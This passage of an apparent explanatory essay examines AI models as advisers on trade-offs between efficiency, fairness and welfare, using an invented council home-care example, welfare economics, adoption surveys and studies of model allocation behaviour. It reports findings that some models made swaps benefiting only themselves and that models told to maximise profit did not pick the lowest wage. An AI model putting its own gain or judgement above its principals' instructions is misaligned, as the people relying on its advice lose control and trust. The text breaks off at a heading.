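# AI systems as advisers on fairness, efficiency and welfare in organisations, and who is responsible when they disagree

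## Advice, delegation and how organisations use AI in decisions

An AI adviser is an AI system that recommends a course of action to a person who keeps the formal right to decide. Companies, hospitals and public bodies now use these systems to help divide budgets, order waiting lists or choose whose jobs to cut. These decisions often involve a trade-off between efficiency (the total benefit from given resources) and either fairness in how people share that benefit or the welfare of some of those affected (how well their lives go). Two AI models can give different recommendations in the same case, as can one model on different occasions, but someone must still decide and answer for the result.

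Suppose a council pays carers to visit older and disabled people at home and help them wash, dress and eat. It serves a compact town and a rural district, and its budget covers only one of three plans. Plan A provides the most hours of care in total by sending most of the carers to the town, where shorter journeys leave more of each shift for care. Plan B gives every client the same hours in both districts. Plan C puts the rural district first because clients there are worse off, since more of them live alone and they have waited longer for help. The council's director of adult social care, who has the right to decide, types the same description of the plans into three AI models from three companies. One answer recommends Plan A, another Plan B and the third Plan C, each with fluent reasons.

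The council is invented, but it is easy to get real AI models to disagree in this way. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Your Choice of AI Shapes Your Decisions* describes a test in which researchers gave eight models the same workplace dilemma, about a colleague in a responsible job who may be impaired. The article names the models' brands but not their versions. The models differed in how readily they recommended a formal report, and switching one of them to another mode could reverse its advice.

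### What a language model does, and what a scoring model does

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that continues text. The vendor, the company that builds and supplies the model, first trains it on a vast body of writing to estimate how probable each possible next word or piece of a word is in a given passage. The vendor then uses further training, known as alignment training, to steer the model towards chosen behaviour and values. To produce an answer, the model estimates these probabilities, picks one word or piece of a word, adds it to the passage, and repeats these steps until the answer is complete.

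In ordinary use, the model makes that pick by a weighted random draw. Suppose that when it is about to name a plan, it gives Plan A a probability of 55%, Plan B 35% and Plan C 10%. A director who asks once will most likely get Plan A, but if she asks twenty times she should expect Plan B about seven times. Earlier draws also affect later ones. If an answer happens to open with the long waits in the rural district, it becomes more likely to end with Plan C. Technical users can reduce the randomness, but a reworded question or an updated model may still produce a different answer. So when three models are each asked once and disagree, some of the disagreement may be due to chance.

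A scoring model does a narrower job. The council might enter a resident's age, recent falls and hospital stays, and get back the probability that this person will go into hospital within a year. The same inputs normally give the same score, and after a year the council can compare the scores with what happened. The Local Government Association's *State of the sector* (2025), a survey of English councils, similarly distinguishes "predictive AI", which tries to predict an outcome for an individual or to assign people to a service, from "generative AI", which produces text or images. One of its examples of predictive AI is assigning someone to an adult social care pathway, so once somebody has set a threshold, a score can determine which pathway a person is assigned to.

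The language model's recommendation is harder to check because it combines predictions (how many hours Plan A would yield, how many rural clients would go without) with a view of how much each of these matters. Hospital records can settle a dispute about the predictions, but not about whether extra hours in the town outweigh longer waits in the countryside.

### From information to delegation

The director can use the same software in different ways. She might ask it only for information, such as travel times, hours of care under each plan and the number of clients who live alone, and then compare the plans herself. Or she might ask it to recommend a plan, and consider its answer alongside the views of her staff and the people who receive care.

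Under recommendation with human sign-off, the recommended plan goes ahead unless the approver stops it. This default distinguishes sign-off from advice, although the two look similar on paper because a person approves the result in both. Under sign-off, the paperwork arrives complete and the approver's part is to approve it. The record looks the same whether she spends a morning on it or ten seconds.

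An organisation delegates a decision to an AI system when the system's choice takes effect without a person deciding each case. The council would be delegating if software moved carers between the two districts every week while the director saw only the quarterly totals. She could still change the rules or switch the software off, but nobody would have decided where the carers worked in any given week.

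### Formal and real authority

Well before language models, economists distinguished approving a decision from controlling it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. They use differences in what people know to explain why someone with formal authority may lack real authority.

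In their model a superior (the "principal") and a subordinate (the "agent") face several possible projects whose payoffs neither knows at first. Each can spend effort on finding out. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the superior is informed, she picks the project she likes best, which is worth *B* to her. If she is not but the subordinate is, he proposes the project that *he* likes best, and she accepts it. His favourite is worth on average only a fraction α of *B* to her, where α measures how far their interests agree. With *g*(*E*) for the cost of her own effort, her expected payoff is

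*E*·*B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·α·*B* − *g*(*E*).

The subordinate has real authority whenever he is informed and his superior is not, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)·*e*. If, for illustration, the council's director can master one such question in five (*E* = 0.2) and her adviser has a well-founded answer nine times in ten (*e* = 0.9), the adviser's choice prevails in 72% of cases, although she could have overruled every one of them. Before counting her effort, she gets about 85% of the best possible result with α at 0.9 and 56% with α at 0.5. Even 56% is better than the 20% she would get by relying on herself. In this model, rubber-stamping is therefore sensible for a superior who knows little, rather than a sign of laziness. Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency, which most public managers face often, both shift real authority to the subordinate.

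The choice of which options to present also affects the decision. Before the superior chooses, the party without formal authority reports payoffs he has learned, and he decides which ones to include. Suppose the director asks a model to draw up the options as well as rank them, and it returns three versions of a plan that favours the town. She can choose any of the three, and nobody has overruled her, but she never sees Plan C.

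Some boards and investment committees already use AI to inform their decisions. Capgemini Research Institute's *Inside the C-Suite* (2026) retells the case of a Swiss chairman who had ChatGPT generate discussion questions and decision options from the board papers before meetings. It also describes General Atlantic, an American investment firm that has added an AI system called Ada to its investment committee without giving it a vote. Ada therefore has no formal authority, but it may still influence the committee's decisions. Its output reportedly agrees with the human members 80–90% of the time. That could be because Ada follows the committee's habits, but it could equally be because the committee has learned to rely on Ada.

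The analogy has limits, because the human subordinate in the theoretical model wants something for himself, such as a better career or an easier task. But the argument still applies to a language model without such a motive if its recommendations depart from what the organisation wants, so that α falls below one. Joshua Foster, an economist at Ivey Business School, found such a departure when he told several language models to maximise shareholders' profit and they did not choose the lowest wage on offer.

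A second difference is that overruling software doesn't reduce its effort. Aghion and Tirole argue that giving a subordinate formal authority makes him work harder, because he no longer fears that his boss will overturn his proposal. That reason for delegating doesn't apply to software, so the case for delegating to it rests mostly on saving human time.

### How common AI advice is

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent estimates of how many firms use AI differ by more than a factor of ten. Its own survey is probably the best available. With research funding and in partnership with the Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England, the Bundesbank and Macquarie University, the researchers put the same questions to senior executives at nearly 6,000 American, British, German and Australian firms between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69% of the firms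 used some kind of AI and 41% used language models to generate text. In a typical week, 28% of the executives did not use AI themselves, 41% used it for up to an hour, and only 7% used it for more than five hours. The survey did not measure advice on decisions, but it suggests that most executives do not consult AI on much, since they use it for an hour a week at most, including for drafting.

Capgemini Research Institute surveyed 500 top executives in August and September 2025 and asked directly whether they use AI tools "to support or inform strategic, C-level decision-making". 17% said they do so actively and 42% selectively. When AI contradicts their judgement, 1% said they usually follow it and 16% that they usually override it; the rest question it further, rerun the analysis or talk to their team. Only 1% expected AI to be mainly making strategic decisions without supervision within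 three years. Capgemini sells AI consulting, and its definition of AI includes forecasting dashboards, so the 17% is more likely too high than too low as a measure of advice from language models. *How boards are using AI today* (Cooper and Morrison, 2026), a survey of 92 public and 14 private companies for the accounting firm Deloitte, found more hesitant use. Most respondents did not know whether their directors use AI at all, and the known uses were mostly summaries and preparation for meetings.

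INSEAD Knowledge's article, among others, repeats the claim that one manager in five lets AI make final decisions about staff. The claim comes from Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired*, which is based on an online survey of 1,342 American managers that Pollfish ran in June 2025. In that sample, 65% used AI at work, and 94% of those used it for decisions about the people who report to them, a category that ranged from writing training materials to dismissals. Some let AI decide without human input, 5% all the time and 16% often. If these are shares of the managers who use AI for decisions about their staff, as the wording suggests, they amount to about 13% of everyone surveyed. Nearly all the managers also said they would step in if they disagreed with the AI.

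There is reason to discount even that, because Resume Builder is a commercial careers site with an interest in headlines. *Survey of Managers Highlights the Widespread Use and Potential Risks* (2025), an article by employment lawyers in Law and the Workplace, begins its discussion of the results with "If a recent survey is to be believed". Yotzov and colleagues cite research in which impostors made up as much as 80% of a paid online sample aimed at a narrow group such as executives. Their own American panel is unpaid, and Atlanta Fed staff verify respondents' identities. A similar company to Resume Builder, ResumeTemplates.com, reported in *3 in 5 Managers Use AI To Decide Who Gets Laid Off* (2026) that two in five managers had let AI make a layoff decision with no human review, but it surveyed only managers who already use AI.

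Ivey Business School cites a survey of 250 executives by the consultancy Gartner in November 2025, which it says found that 17% of organisations use AI to assist decisions and 32% expect to within three years. The likely source is Gartner (2026), published in April, which surveyed 469 chief executives and other senior executives and was completed at the end of 2025. It includes the 32% figure and also reports that 27% expect their organisations to operate mainly without human intervention, but both are forecasts. It gives 17% only as the share who expect AI to change their customer base significantly. Ivey's 17% may come from an earlier cut of the data, but it has no visible support as a measure of present use. Gartner (2025) is more useful on present practice. It found that 15% of 360 managers responsible for business software were considering, piloting or deploying AI agents that need no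 human oversight. The share with such agents in use must be smaller, because the 15% includes managers who were only considering them.

Surveys suggest that far more public servants use AI than use it to inform decisions. ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026) takes its figure from a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries. Gallup's polling for the last quarter of 2025 found that 43% of American public-sector employees use AI at least a few times a year and 21% use it frequently, according to Semafor's *More employees are using AI, survey finds*. In a survey by New Zealand's Public Service Association, a trade union, 7% of public servants said they use AI or automated decision-making to inform decisions, according to the NZ Herald. These surveys cover different countries and dates, so their figures are only roughly comparable. But a review of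 101 published cases from British local government, summarised in LPIP Hub's *AI in Local Government*, also found that language models were used mainly for notes, transcription, drafting and translation.

Some English councils are using or exploring AI in adult social care, which includes home care. In a Local Government Association survey run between December 2024 and February 2025, 83% of responding councils were using or exploring generative AI and 20% predictive AI. Of those using or exploring any kind of AI, 44% did so in adult social care, and 68% were paying outside suppliers or arranging to. Only a third of councils replied, and the association warns against generalising the results to the others.

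The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers, much of it simpler than AI. Among managers who used such software, the most common worry, which 28% raised, was unclear accountability when a decision turns out wrong. A person is accountable for a decision when somebody can require her to explain it, answer for it and put things right. She is responsible for an outcome when others can fairly praise or blame her for it. A person or organisation is liable when a court or regulator can make them pay compensation or bear some other penalty.

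*AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025) quotes the rule in a 1979 IBM training manual that a computer must never make a management decision because it "can never be held accountable". The rule forbids the council to let unsupervised software move its carers around, but it doesn't cover a director who takes ten seconds to sign a plan that a model picked from options the model drew up.

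## Efficiency, fairness and welfare as rival aims

The three AI models in the council example were given the same description of the plans and recommended different ones. This can happen even if none of them makes a factual error. Suppose that the town and the rural district have the same number of clients, and that clients within a district all fare alike. Suppose also that an assessor scores each plan's benefit to each district by how well the clients there would live under it, with 0 meaning life without any home care. Plan A scores 60 for the town and 20 for the rural district. Plan B scores 45 and 30, because equal hours do less for rural clients, more of whom live alone and have nobody to help them between visits. Plan C scores 36 in both districts.

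### The main criteria

Economists and philosophers have several tests for ranking options like these. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gives compact versions of most of them. Below, *x*₁ is the benefit to the first person or group, *x*₂ the benefit to the second, and so on up to *x*ₙ.

- A plan is Pareto efficient if no other available plan would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off.
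- The utilitarian sum ranks plans by total benefit, *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ. In the council case this total is the measure of efficiency.
- Maximin ranks plans by the benefit to whoever gets least, min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), so the best plan is the one that is best for the worst off.
- Equal shares requires *x*₁ = *x*₂ = … = *x*ₙ. If no plan achieves that, the nearest is the one with the smallest gap between top and bottom.
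- A plan is envy-free if nobody, judging by their own preferences, would rather have what someone else gets.
- The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It adds up the gaps between all pairs and scales the result by the average benefit *x̄*: *G* = Σⱼ Σₖ |*x*ⱼ − *x*ₖ| / (2*n*²*x̄*). It is 0 when everyone gets the same and comes close to 1 when one member of a large group gets everything. With only two districts it cannot exceed 0.5.

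The table also includes the product of the two benefits, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 as a solution to bargaining between two parties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, this product is a compromise between the sum and maximin.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the town | 60 | 45 | 36 |
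| Benefit to the rural district | 20 | 30 | 36 |
| Sum | **80** | 75 | 72 |
| Product | 1,200 | **1,350** | 1,296 |
| Lowest benefit (maximin) | 20 | 30 | **36** |
| Gini coefficient | 0.25 | 0.10 | **0** |

Pareto efficiency can't help the director choose, because any switch between the three plans helps one district and hurts the other, which makes all three Pareto efficient. Most public decisions are like this. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed asking instead whether the winners could compensate the losers. Switching from Plan B to Plan A gives the town 15 points and takes 10 from the rural district, so if points were money, the town could compensate the rural district and still have 5 left. But clients in the town can't transfer the benefit of being washed and dressed, and if nobody pays the compensation, rural clients are left worse off. Much cost-benefit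 analysis works in a similar way, by adding up what people are willing to pay. The Stanford entry criticises such methods for favouring the rich, who can offer more for what they want.

"Equal" is also ambiguous, since it can mean equal hours for every client, as in Plan B, or equal benefit for the districts, as in Plan C. If clients compare their hours of care, Plan B is also the only envy-free plan, because rural clients would prefer the town's hours under Plan A and town clients would prefer the rural hours under Plan C. One AI adviser could therefore recommend Plan B as the fair plan and another Plan C, both with good reason, so the director learns little from the word "fair" until she knows which criterion the adviser used.

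Equality can also be wasteful. Hosseini and Khanna give an example with two people and three objects, say a lamp, a radio and a clock. Ann values them at 45, 20 and 35 points, and Bob at 35, 40 and 25. If Ann gets the clock and Bob the lamp, each has 35 points. But if Ann gets the lamp and Bob the other two, she has 45 and he has 65, so both are better off and the equal division is not Pareto efficient. Ann now envies Bob, since she values his two objects at 55. The highest total, 120, comes from giving Ann the lamp and the clock and Bob the radio. No way of handing out all three objects is envy-free, so avoiding envy means leaving at least one unallocated. The philosopher Derek Parfit's "levelling-down objection" to egalitarianism is that there is nothing good about reaching equality by making people worse off. The objection does not apply to Plan C, because the town's loss there makes possible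 a gain in the countryside.

### Fair procedures and equal treatment of groups

So far fairness has meant fair shares, but the way a decision is made can also be fair or unfair. Suppose the council can afford one extra carer, who must work in one district and would do equal good in either. By the utilitarian sum, tossing a coin is no better than simply sending her to the town, yet the coin gives both districts an equal chance. The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection in 1967 against judging policies by expected total benefit. The philosopher John Broome later complicated it with a lottery in which either both sides win or neither does. This gives equal results as well as equal chances, so it seems better still, but according to the Stanford entry it is hard to construct a criterion that ranks all these options as intuition suggests. A fair draw answers the complaint of never having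 had a chance, but it doesn't help someone who still has no carer.

Equal treatment of groups is also different from equal shares. Researchers who study unequal opportunities compare the average outcomes of people who share a circumstance they did not choose, such as race or social background. These averages can be equal even when shares are not. If half the women score 70 and half score 10, and the same is true of the men, both sexes average 40, and comparing the averages shows no unequal treatment of men and women. Plan C, with its equal districts, could still leave one ethnic group worse served in both districts.

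### How much total benefit to give up for equality

A social welfare function combines everyone's benefits into one number, *W*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), and ranks the options by it. The sum, the product and the minimum are all examples. Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, used a family of such functions in which one number, the inequality aversion *e*, sets how much total benefit may be given up for a more equal division. In the form that Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, explains to students, and leaving out a division by *n* that doesn't affect the ranking, it is

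*W* = Σ *x*ᵢ^(1−*e*) / (1−*e*), or *W* = Σ log *x*ᵢ when *e* = 1.

Economists call this form isoelastic. Giving one more point to a district that has *x* points adds about *x*^(−*e*) to *W*. Under Plan A, an extra point for the rural district counts the same as one for the town if *e* = 0, three times as much if *e* = 1 and nine times as much if *e* = 2. At *e* = 0 the function is the sum, at *e* = 1 it ranks the plans as the product does, and as *e* grows it approaches maximin.

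Values of *W* are hard to read, so Atkinson converted them into an "equally distributed equivalent", the level which would be exactly as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. For the council's plans it comes to:

| Inequality aversion *e* | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **40.0** | 37.5 | 36.0 |
| 0.5 | **37.3** | 37.1 | 36.0 |
| 1 | 34.6 | **36.7** | 36.0 |
| 2 | 30.0 | **36.0** | **36.0** |
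| 5 | 23.7 | 34.1 | **36.0** |

The best plan changes from A to B at *e* of about 0.54, where 60^0.46 + 20^0.46 and 45^0.46 + 30^0.46 both equal about 10.54. It changes from B to C at *e* = 2, where the function sums −1/*x* and the plans tie exactly, because 1/45 + 1/30 and 1/36 + 1/36 both equal 1/18.

Atkinson's way to interpret a value of 1 or 2 is to imagine a bucket that leaks as it carries money from a richer person to a poorer one, and ask how big a leak is acceptable. If the richer person has twice the income, Creedy calculates that someone with *e* = 1 would accept losing 50 cents of each dollar, and someone with *e* = 0.2 would accept losing 13 cents. By the same formula, someone with *e* = 2 would accept losing 75 cents. In the council case, moving from Plan A to Plan B takes 15 points from the town and gives 10 to the rural district, while moving from B to C takes 9 and gives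 6. Each move loses a third of the points taken, but the town starts three times as well off as the district in the first move and only one and a half times as well off in the second, so choosing Plan C requires much more aversion to inequality.

In 1953 the economist John Harsanyi proposed judging a society as if you had an equal chance of being anyone in it. An observer who maximises her expected benefit would then choose Plan A, which has an average of 40. The philosopher John Rawls instead gave absolute priority to the worst off, a rule known as maximin, which favours Plan C. (He applied it to goods such as income and rights, not to welfare itself.) Harsanyi's thought experiment doesn't settle the dispute, because an observer who strongly dislikes risk would still come close to maximin. Both ends of the scale also have awkward results. Maximising the sum ranks a split of 80 and 1 above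 one of 40 and 40, and maximin ranks 21 and 21 above 60 and 20.

Some views do not fit the formula at any value of *e*. Harry Frankfurt argued that only people below some threshold deserve priority. Egalitarians who care about how people stand relative to one another also cannot use the formula, because it gives each person a separate term. The formula better fits Parfit's "priority view", which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, whatever others have.

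HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting future costs and benefits, used to appraise British public spending, includes a number that looks like *e* but measures something different. It describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer. The guidance lists estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5, and adopts 1.0. The council would choose Plan B if it used any of these as *e*. However, the council's scores already measure how well clients live, and someone might accept that a pound does more for a poor person than for a rich one but still think that a point of welfare counts the same whoever gets it. For the council's purposes, that view means *e* = 0.

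Official guidance also leaves the choice to judgement rather than calculation. According to the Greater London Authority's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review*, the new edition bases value for money on a balanced judgement that includes distributional effects, rather than on a single headline figure. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomes stronger guidance to weight benefits by who receives them "where relevant", though someone must still decide when weighting is relevant.

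### Factual and value disagreement

Three advisers can agree on every fact and still disagree about what to do. Given the same six benefit figures, an adviser with *e* = 0 will recommend Plan A, one with *e* = 1 Plan B and one with *e* = 3 Plan C. They would still agree that Plan C is the most equal. The worse-off district gets 25% of the total benefit under Plan A, 40% under Plan B and 50% under Plan C, and Atkinson showed that when the pattern is this clear, every positive value of *e* gives the same ranking by inequality. The advisers disagree about how much total benefit greater equality is worth. This is a value disagreement, meaning one about how to weigh results, and more data on the plans will not resolve it.

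A recommendation therefore contains a value judgement even when the adviser states none. This is true of an AI adviser even if it has no number *e* stored anywhere. If it accepts the six figures, uses nothing else and recommends Plan A, it has given the same advice as someone with an inequality aversion below 0.54. Recommending the plan that delivers the most care amounts to setting *e* at zero, although it sounds like a technical answer. Economists who advise governments are in the same position, since policy advice can hardly avoid value judgements, as the Stanford entry observes. Atkinson made the judgement visible by giving it a symbol. Creedy complains that half a century later people still quote the Gini coefficient, *G*, with almost no mention of the values implicit in it. A common way to combine *G* with average benefit is to multiply the average by 1 − *G*. This gives the three plans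 scores of 30, 33.75 and 36, so a director who adopted the score as a neutral summary would have chosen Plan C.

A factual disagreement is about what effects an option would have. Suppose two advisers both judge plans by total benefit, but one thinks traffic will cancel out some of the time saved in the town and estimates the town's benefit under Plan A at 54 instead of 60. Plan A's total falls to 74, one point below Plan B's, so this adviser recommends B. The advisers still share the same values, and the council could settle the matter by timing some journeys.

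Recommendations alone don't show whether advisers disagree about the facts or the values. An adviser who expects traffic and goes by the sum recommends Plan B, as does one who expects no traffic and has *e* = 1. These two disagree about both the facts and the values, and they would recommend different plans if the traffic turned out to be light. To tell the two kinds of disagreement apart, the director has to give every adviser the same figures and see whether the advice still differs, asking each language model several times to allow for chance.

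The example doesn't fully separate facts from values, because its figures already contain value judgements. Suppose that benefit has two parts, health and company, each scored 1 or 2. In the first outcome, a client scores 1 on both and her neighbour scores 2 on both. In the second, each client scores 1 on one part and 2 on the other. If a high score on one part makes up for a low score on the other, and inequality matters a lot, the second outcome is better because it leaves the two clients equally well off. If nothing makes up for a lack of either, and inequality doesn't matter, the second outcome is worse because both clients lack something important. An assessor who combines health and company into one score has therefore judged how far one can make up for the other before anyone chooses a value of *e*.

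### When the aims agree

Sometimes one option is best for efficiency, fairness and welfare. If the council could hire carers who already live in the rural district, they would avoid most of the driving, and the resulting Plan D might score 48 in both districts. Plan D has the highest sum (96), the highest product (2,304), the highest minimum (48) and a Gini coefficient of zero. In general, when there are two districts, a plan with both a higher total and a higher minimum than its rivals ranks first at every value of *e*. Clients in the town would still prefer Plan A, which gives them 60, so a plan that is best on every criterion can leave some people worse off than they would be under another plan.

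*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) simulated dividing work among twelve small language models of unequal ability, which stood in for people. Fairness was 1 − *G* for the number of tasks each received, and efficiency was correct answers relative to their cost. The study tested AI models as allocators and, for comparison, some simple rules. Random assignment scored 0.817 on fairness and 33.8 on efficiency. A rule that gave the next task to whoever had received the fewest, and broke ties in favour of the recipient with the best returns, did better on both, scoring 0.959 and 38.9. But a rule that pursued efficiency alone scored 122.2 on efficiency and only 0.250 on fairness.

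Shi and colleagues built their simulation to make the aims conflict, but a careless allocation could still be improved on both. An organisation has to trade one aim for the other only when it has run out of such improvements. The director should therefore ask whether there is a Plan D before she worries about *e*, particularly if an AI model drew up her list of options.

### Can anyone compare welfare between people?

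Most of the calculations above, including the sum and maximin, assume that the assessor can put the two districts on one scale. Some economists have long objected that this is impossible because nobody can compare one person's experience with another's. In the 1930s, the economist Lionel Robbins did much to persuade his colleagues that a science should avoid value judgements, although he later explained that he considered comparisons between people useful and necessary.

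The objection is strong. Suppose each rural point is really worth three town points. The plans then score (60, 60), (45, 90) and (36, 108). The sum now favours Plan C and maximin favours Plan A, the reverse of before, only because the unit for one district has changed.

One reply is to use criteria that don't need a common unit. One such criterion picks the plan with the highest product of scores. Tripling the rural scores triples every plan's product, so Plan B still wins. Another is envy-freeness, which needs only each person's own preferences. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, Baccelli (2022) accepts that results of this kind refute the narrow claim that social choice requires comparisons of welfare, but defends a broader version. This reply also has a drawback in the council case, because a criterion that gives the same answer whichever district is worse off can't give priority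 to the worse off, and that priority is the whole argument for Plan C.

Another reply is to compare something other than private experience. Rawls compared people's shares of basic goods. Since a lecture by Amartya Sen was published in 1980, philosophers have debated which measure of advantage egalitarians should use. The candidates include opportunities and capabilities (what a person is able to do or be). The council could count falls, missed meals or days without a visitor. These counts are easier to check than a score for how well someone lives, but choosing what to count is again a value judgement.

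Refusing to compare people's well-being also limits how their preferences can be combined. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are more than two options, no general method can turn people's separate rankings into a consistent social ranking while meeting a few modest conditions, such as respecting unanimity and having no dictator. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the most promising way to avoid this result is to allow the comparisons. Pearce (2022), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, goes further. He likens the traditional theory's assumptions to solipsism, the view that one can be sure only of one's own mind, and holds that welfare economics loses its subject when it leaves out human feelings.

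The comparisons don't have to be exact, either. In the council case, the sum favours Plan A unless a rural point is worth more than 1.5 town points, and maximin favours Plan C unless it is worth more than 1.2. An assessor who has visited clients in both districts may not know whether their scales match exactly, but she may well be confident that the difference is smaller than this.

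## What AI models recommend when these aims conflict

Researchers study how language models weigh efficiency against fairness by asking them to divide a scarce resource, and they usually compare the models' answers with people's. Some report that models give up equality to increase output, while others report that models are stricter about fairness than people are. Much of this apparent conflict exists because the researchers set the models very different tasks.

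### Sharing out work

In October 2025, Shi and colleagues released a simulation of dividing work, built mainly to test 20 leading models released between March and September of that year. Each model played the mayor of a small town and assigned tasks one at a time to twelve residents, played by small language models. A resident earned a commission for every task it received, even if it got the answer wrong, so the number of tasks measured its welfare. The researchers grouped the tasks into 63 sequences in which the same residents kept doing well, so favouring those residents raised both output and inequality. The instructions asked the mayor to be both fair and efficient, and after every assignment the model saw its latest figures for each.

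The score multiplies the fairness figure, 1 − *G*, by the efficiency figure, which the researchers call return on investment (ROI). Doubling one therefore makes up for halving the other.

| Allocator | Fairness (1 − *G*) | Efficiency (ROI) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (1st of 20) | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (5th) | 0.490 | 68.9 | 27.98 |
| GPT-4.1 (6th) | 0.483 | 61.7 | 27.59 |
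| Grok 4 (16th) | 0.619 | 34.9 | 22.20 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning setting (20th) | 0.415 | 44.3 | 17.97 |
| Rule: pick at random | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.63 |
| Rule: fewest tasks so far goes next | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.46 |
| Rule: efficiency only | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.24 |

Picking residents at random outscored 15 of the 20 models, and the other two rules in the table outscored all of them. A fourth rule, which chose among the six residents with the best returns, scored 17.01, below every model. Compared with GPT-5, random assignment is about a quarter less efficient but has almost double the fairness figure, so it wins easily on a score that multiplies the two. But it would rank below all 20 models on efficiency alone, and above all 20 on equality alone.

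The count of 15 is also sensitive to small changes in scoring. GPT-4.1 fell just 0.04 short of the random score. The published scores differ slightly from the product of the two averages beside them, presumably because the researchers scored each sequence separately and then averaged the results. Multiplying the averages instead would put random assignment ahead of 12 models.

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models favour total output, even when this causes severe inequality. They are right about the direction, since every model shared the work less equally than random allocation would. But a model that only maximised output should have come much closer to the 122 that the efficiency rule reached, and the most efficient model, Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS, reached 69. GPT-5 also did worse than DeepSeek-V3 on both aims, which no weighting of the two could justify.

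One likely reason is that some mayors trusted the wrong information. At the start, each model saw the residents' results on standard tests. The number of tasks each resident received correlated more strongly with those results under GPT-5 (0.80) than under DeepSeek-V3 (0.56), and some residents with impressive results turned out to be poor value. Preferring good test results to a good work record is a factual mistake rather than a value judgement, so the ranking reflects both the models' values and their factual mistakes.

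Small changes to the instructions affected the results. When the researchers limited nine of the models to one sentence of reasoning, eight of them shared the work less equally. The detailed figures show that efficiency rose for five of the nine and fell for four, although Shi and colleagues say that it rose in exchange for the lost equality. They also tried to persuade ten models to be fairer. Threatening a penalty for inequality raised the fairness figure by 0.08 on average and cut efficiency by about 6 points, and promising a reward for equality had much the same effect. Presenting fairness as a value in its own right raised the fairness figure by only 0.02. The threat had the largest effect on Claude Sonnet 4, raising fairness by 0.23 and cutting efficiency by 18 points. An organisation could make the allocation more or less equal by including one sentence in the instructions, perhaps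 without meaning to.

### Dividing goods between other people

The simulation required models to balance two aims, whereas Hosseini and Khanna asked only for fairness, without defining it. They tested four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on ten problems that the economists Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe had earlier given to people. In each problem a few people value several goods differently, and in some there is also money to share. Hosseini and Khanna asked each model for the fairest division 100 times per problem.

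People often chose the division that left everyone about equally happy by their own valuations, but the models hardly ever did so unless that division was also envy-free. When equal happiness and envy-freeness conflicted, the models often returned an envy-free division. People also used the money to make the outcome more equal, but GPT-4o was the only model that did.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned envy-free divisions in 51% of its answers, compared with 44% for people. It tended to do this by giving each person the one item they valued most and, if necessary, leaving the rest unallocated, so the result doesn't mean that the models were applying a principle of envy-freeness. In the problems with more goods, every model except GPT-4o often produced divisions that met no clear criterion of fairness or efficiency.

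The results changed when the researchers listed possible divisions and asked which was fairest. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then consistently picked the equal one. A model has to search through many combinations to devise an equal division, but it can recognise one on a list by comparing a few totals. Devising one therefore tests skill as well as values, and a model that fails to do so may still choose one from a list.

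When they weren't explicitly asked for fairness, the models chose the highest total. Telling a model to care about a criterion didn't reliably make it satisfy that criterion. When the researchers told the models that they were among the people sharing the goods, all four changed their answers. The same change to the prompt had no significant effect on people.

### Judging one's own share

In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) always made the model one of the recipients in a division of goods. They asked seven models, including GPT-5.6-Terra from 2026, the same questions that 150 people had answered, and collected about 1,500 answers from each model. In every question, four pirates have divided ten items. One pirate, for example, values the whole treasure at $236 and receives a trophy and a jacket together worth $73 to him. This is more than a proportional share, which would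 be a quarter of the treasure's value to him, or $59. The model has to say whether it finds the share acceptable or, in other versions, whether it would rather swap with another pirate.

People and models both accepted envy-free shares most often, then proportional ones, then shares that meet only a weaker standard, such as being one item short of a quarter. People accepted shares of this last kind about half the time, but most models accepted them far less often. The advanced reasoning models, which work through many steps before they answer, almost never accepted them.

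This difference depends heavily on the question. People judged their share acceptable 73% of the time, compared with 30% for GPT-5.6-Terra. When the question was whether they wanted to swap, people kept what they had 31% of the time and GPT-5.6-Terra 26%. The claim that models are stricter than people therefore rests mainly on the first question. When they could also see how the other pirates had divided the rest, people accepted slightly more shares (86% instead of 80%) and Phi-4, a small model, accepted many more (69% instead of 36%), but GPT-5.6-Terra accepted fewer (19% instead of 33%).

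The swaps suggest that a model that turns down a small share may be trying to get more for itself, and not necessarily applying a demanding standard of fairness. When a swap would benefit both pirates, every model took it more than 80% of the time, while people took it less than half the time. Some people also made swaps that helped the other pirate at their own expense, which most models never did. Three of the seven models were more likely than people to make swaps that helped only themselves.

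Han and colleagues looked for the answer by having another model classify the written reasoning of three of the models. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the models often checked it against a standard, such as a quarter of the total or the absence of envy. When asked about swapping, they reasoned mostly about their own gain, unless the division was already envy-free. The wording of the request therefore affects which criterion a model uses, even if nobody intended to choose one.

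### Choosing between patients

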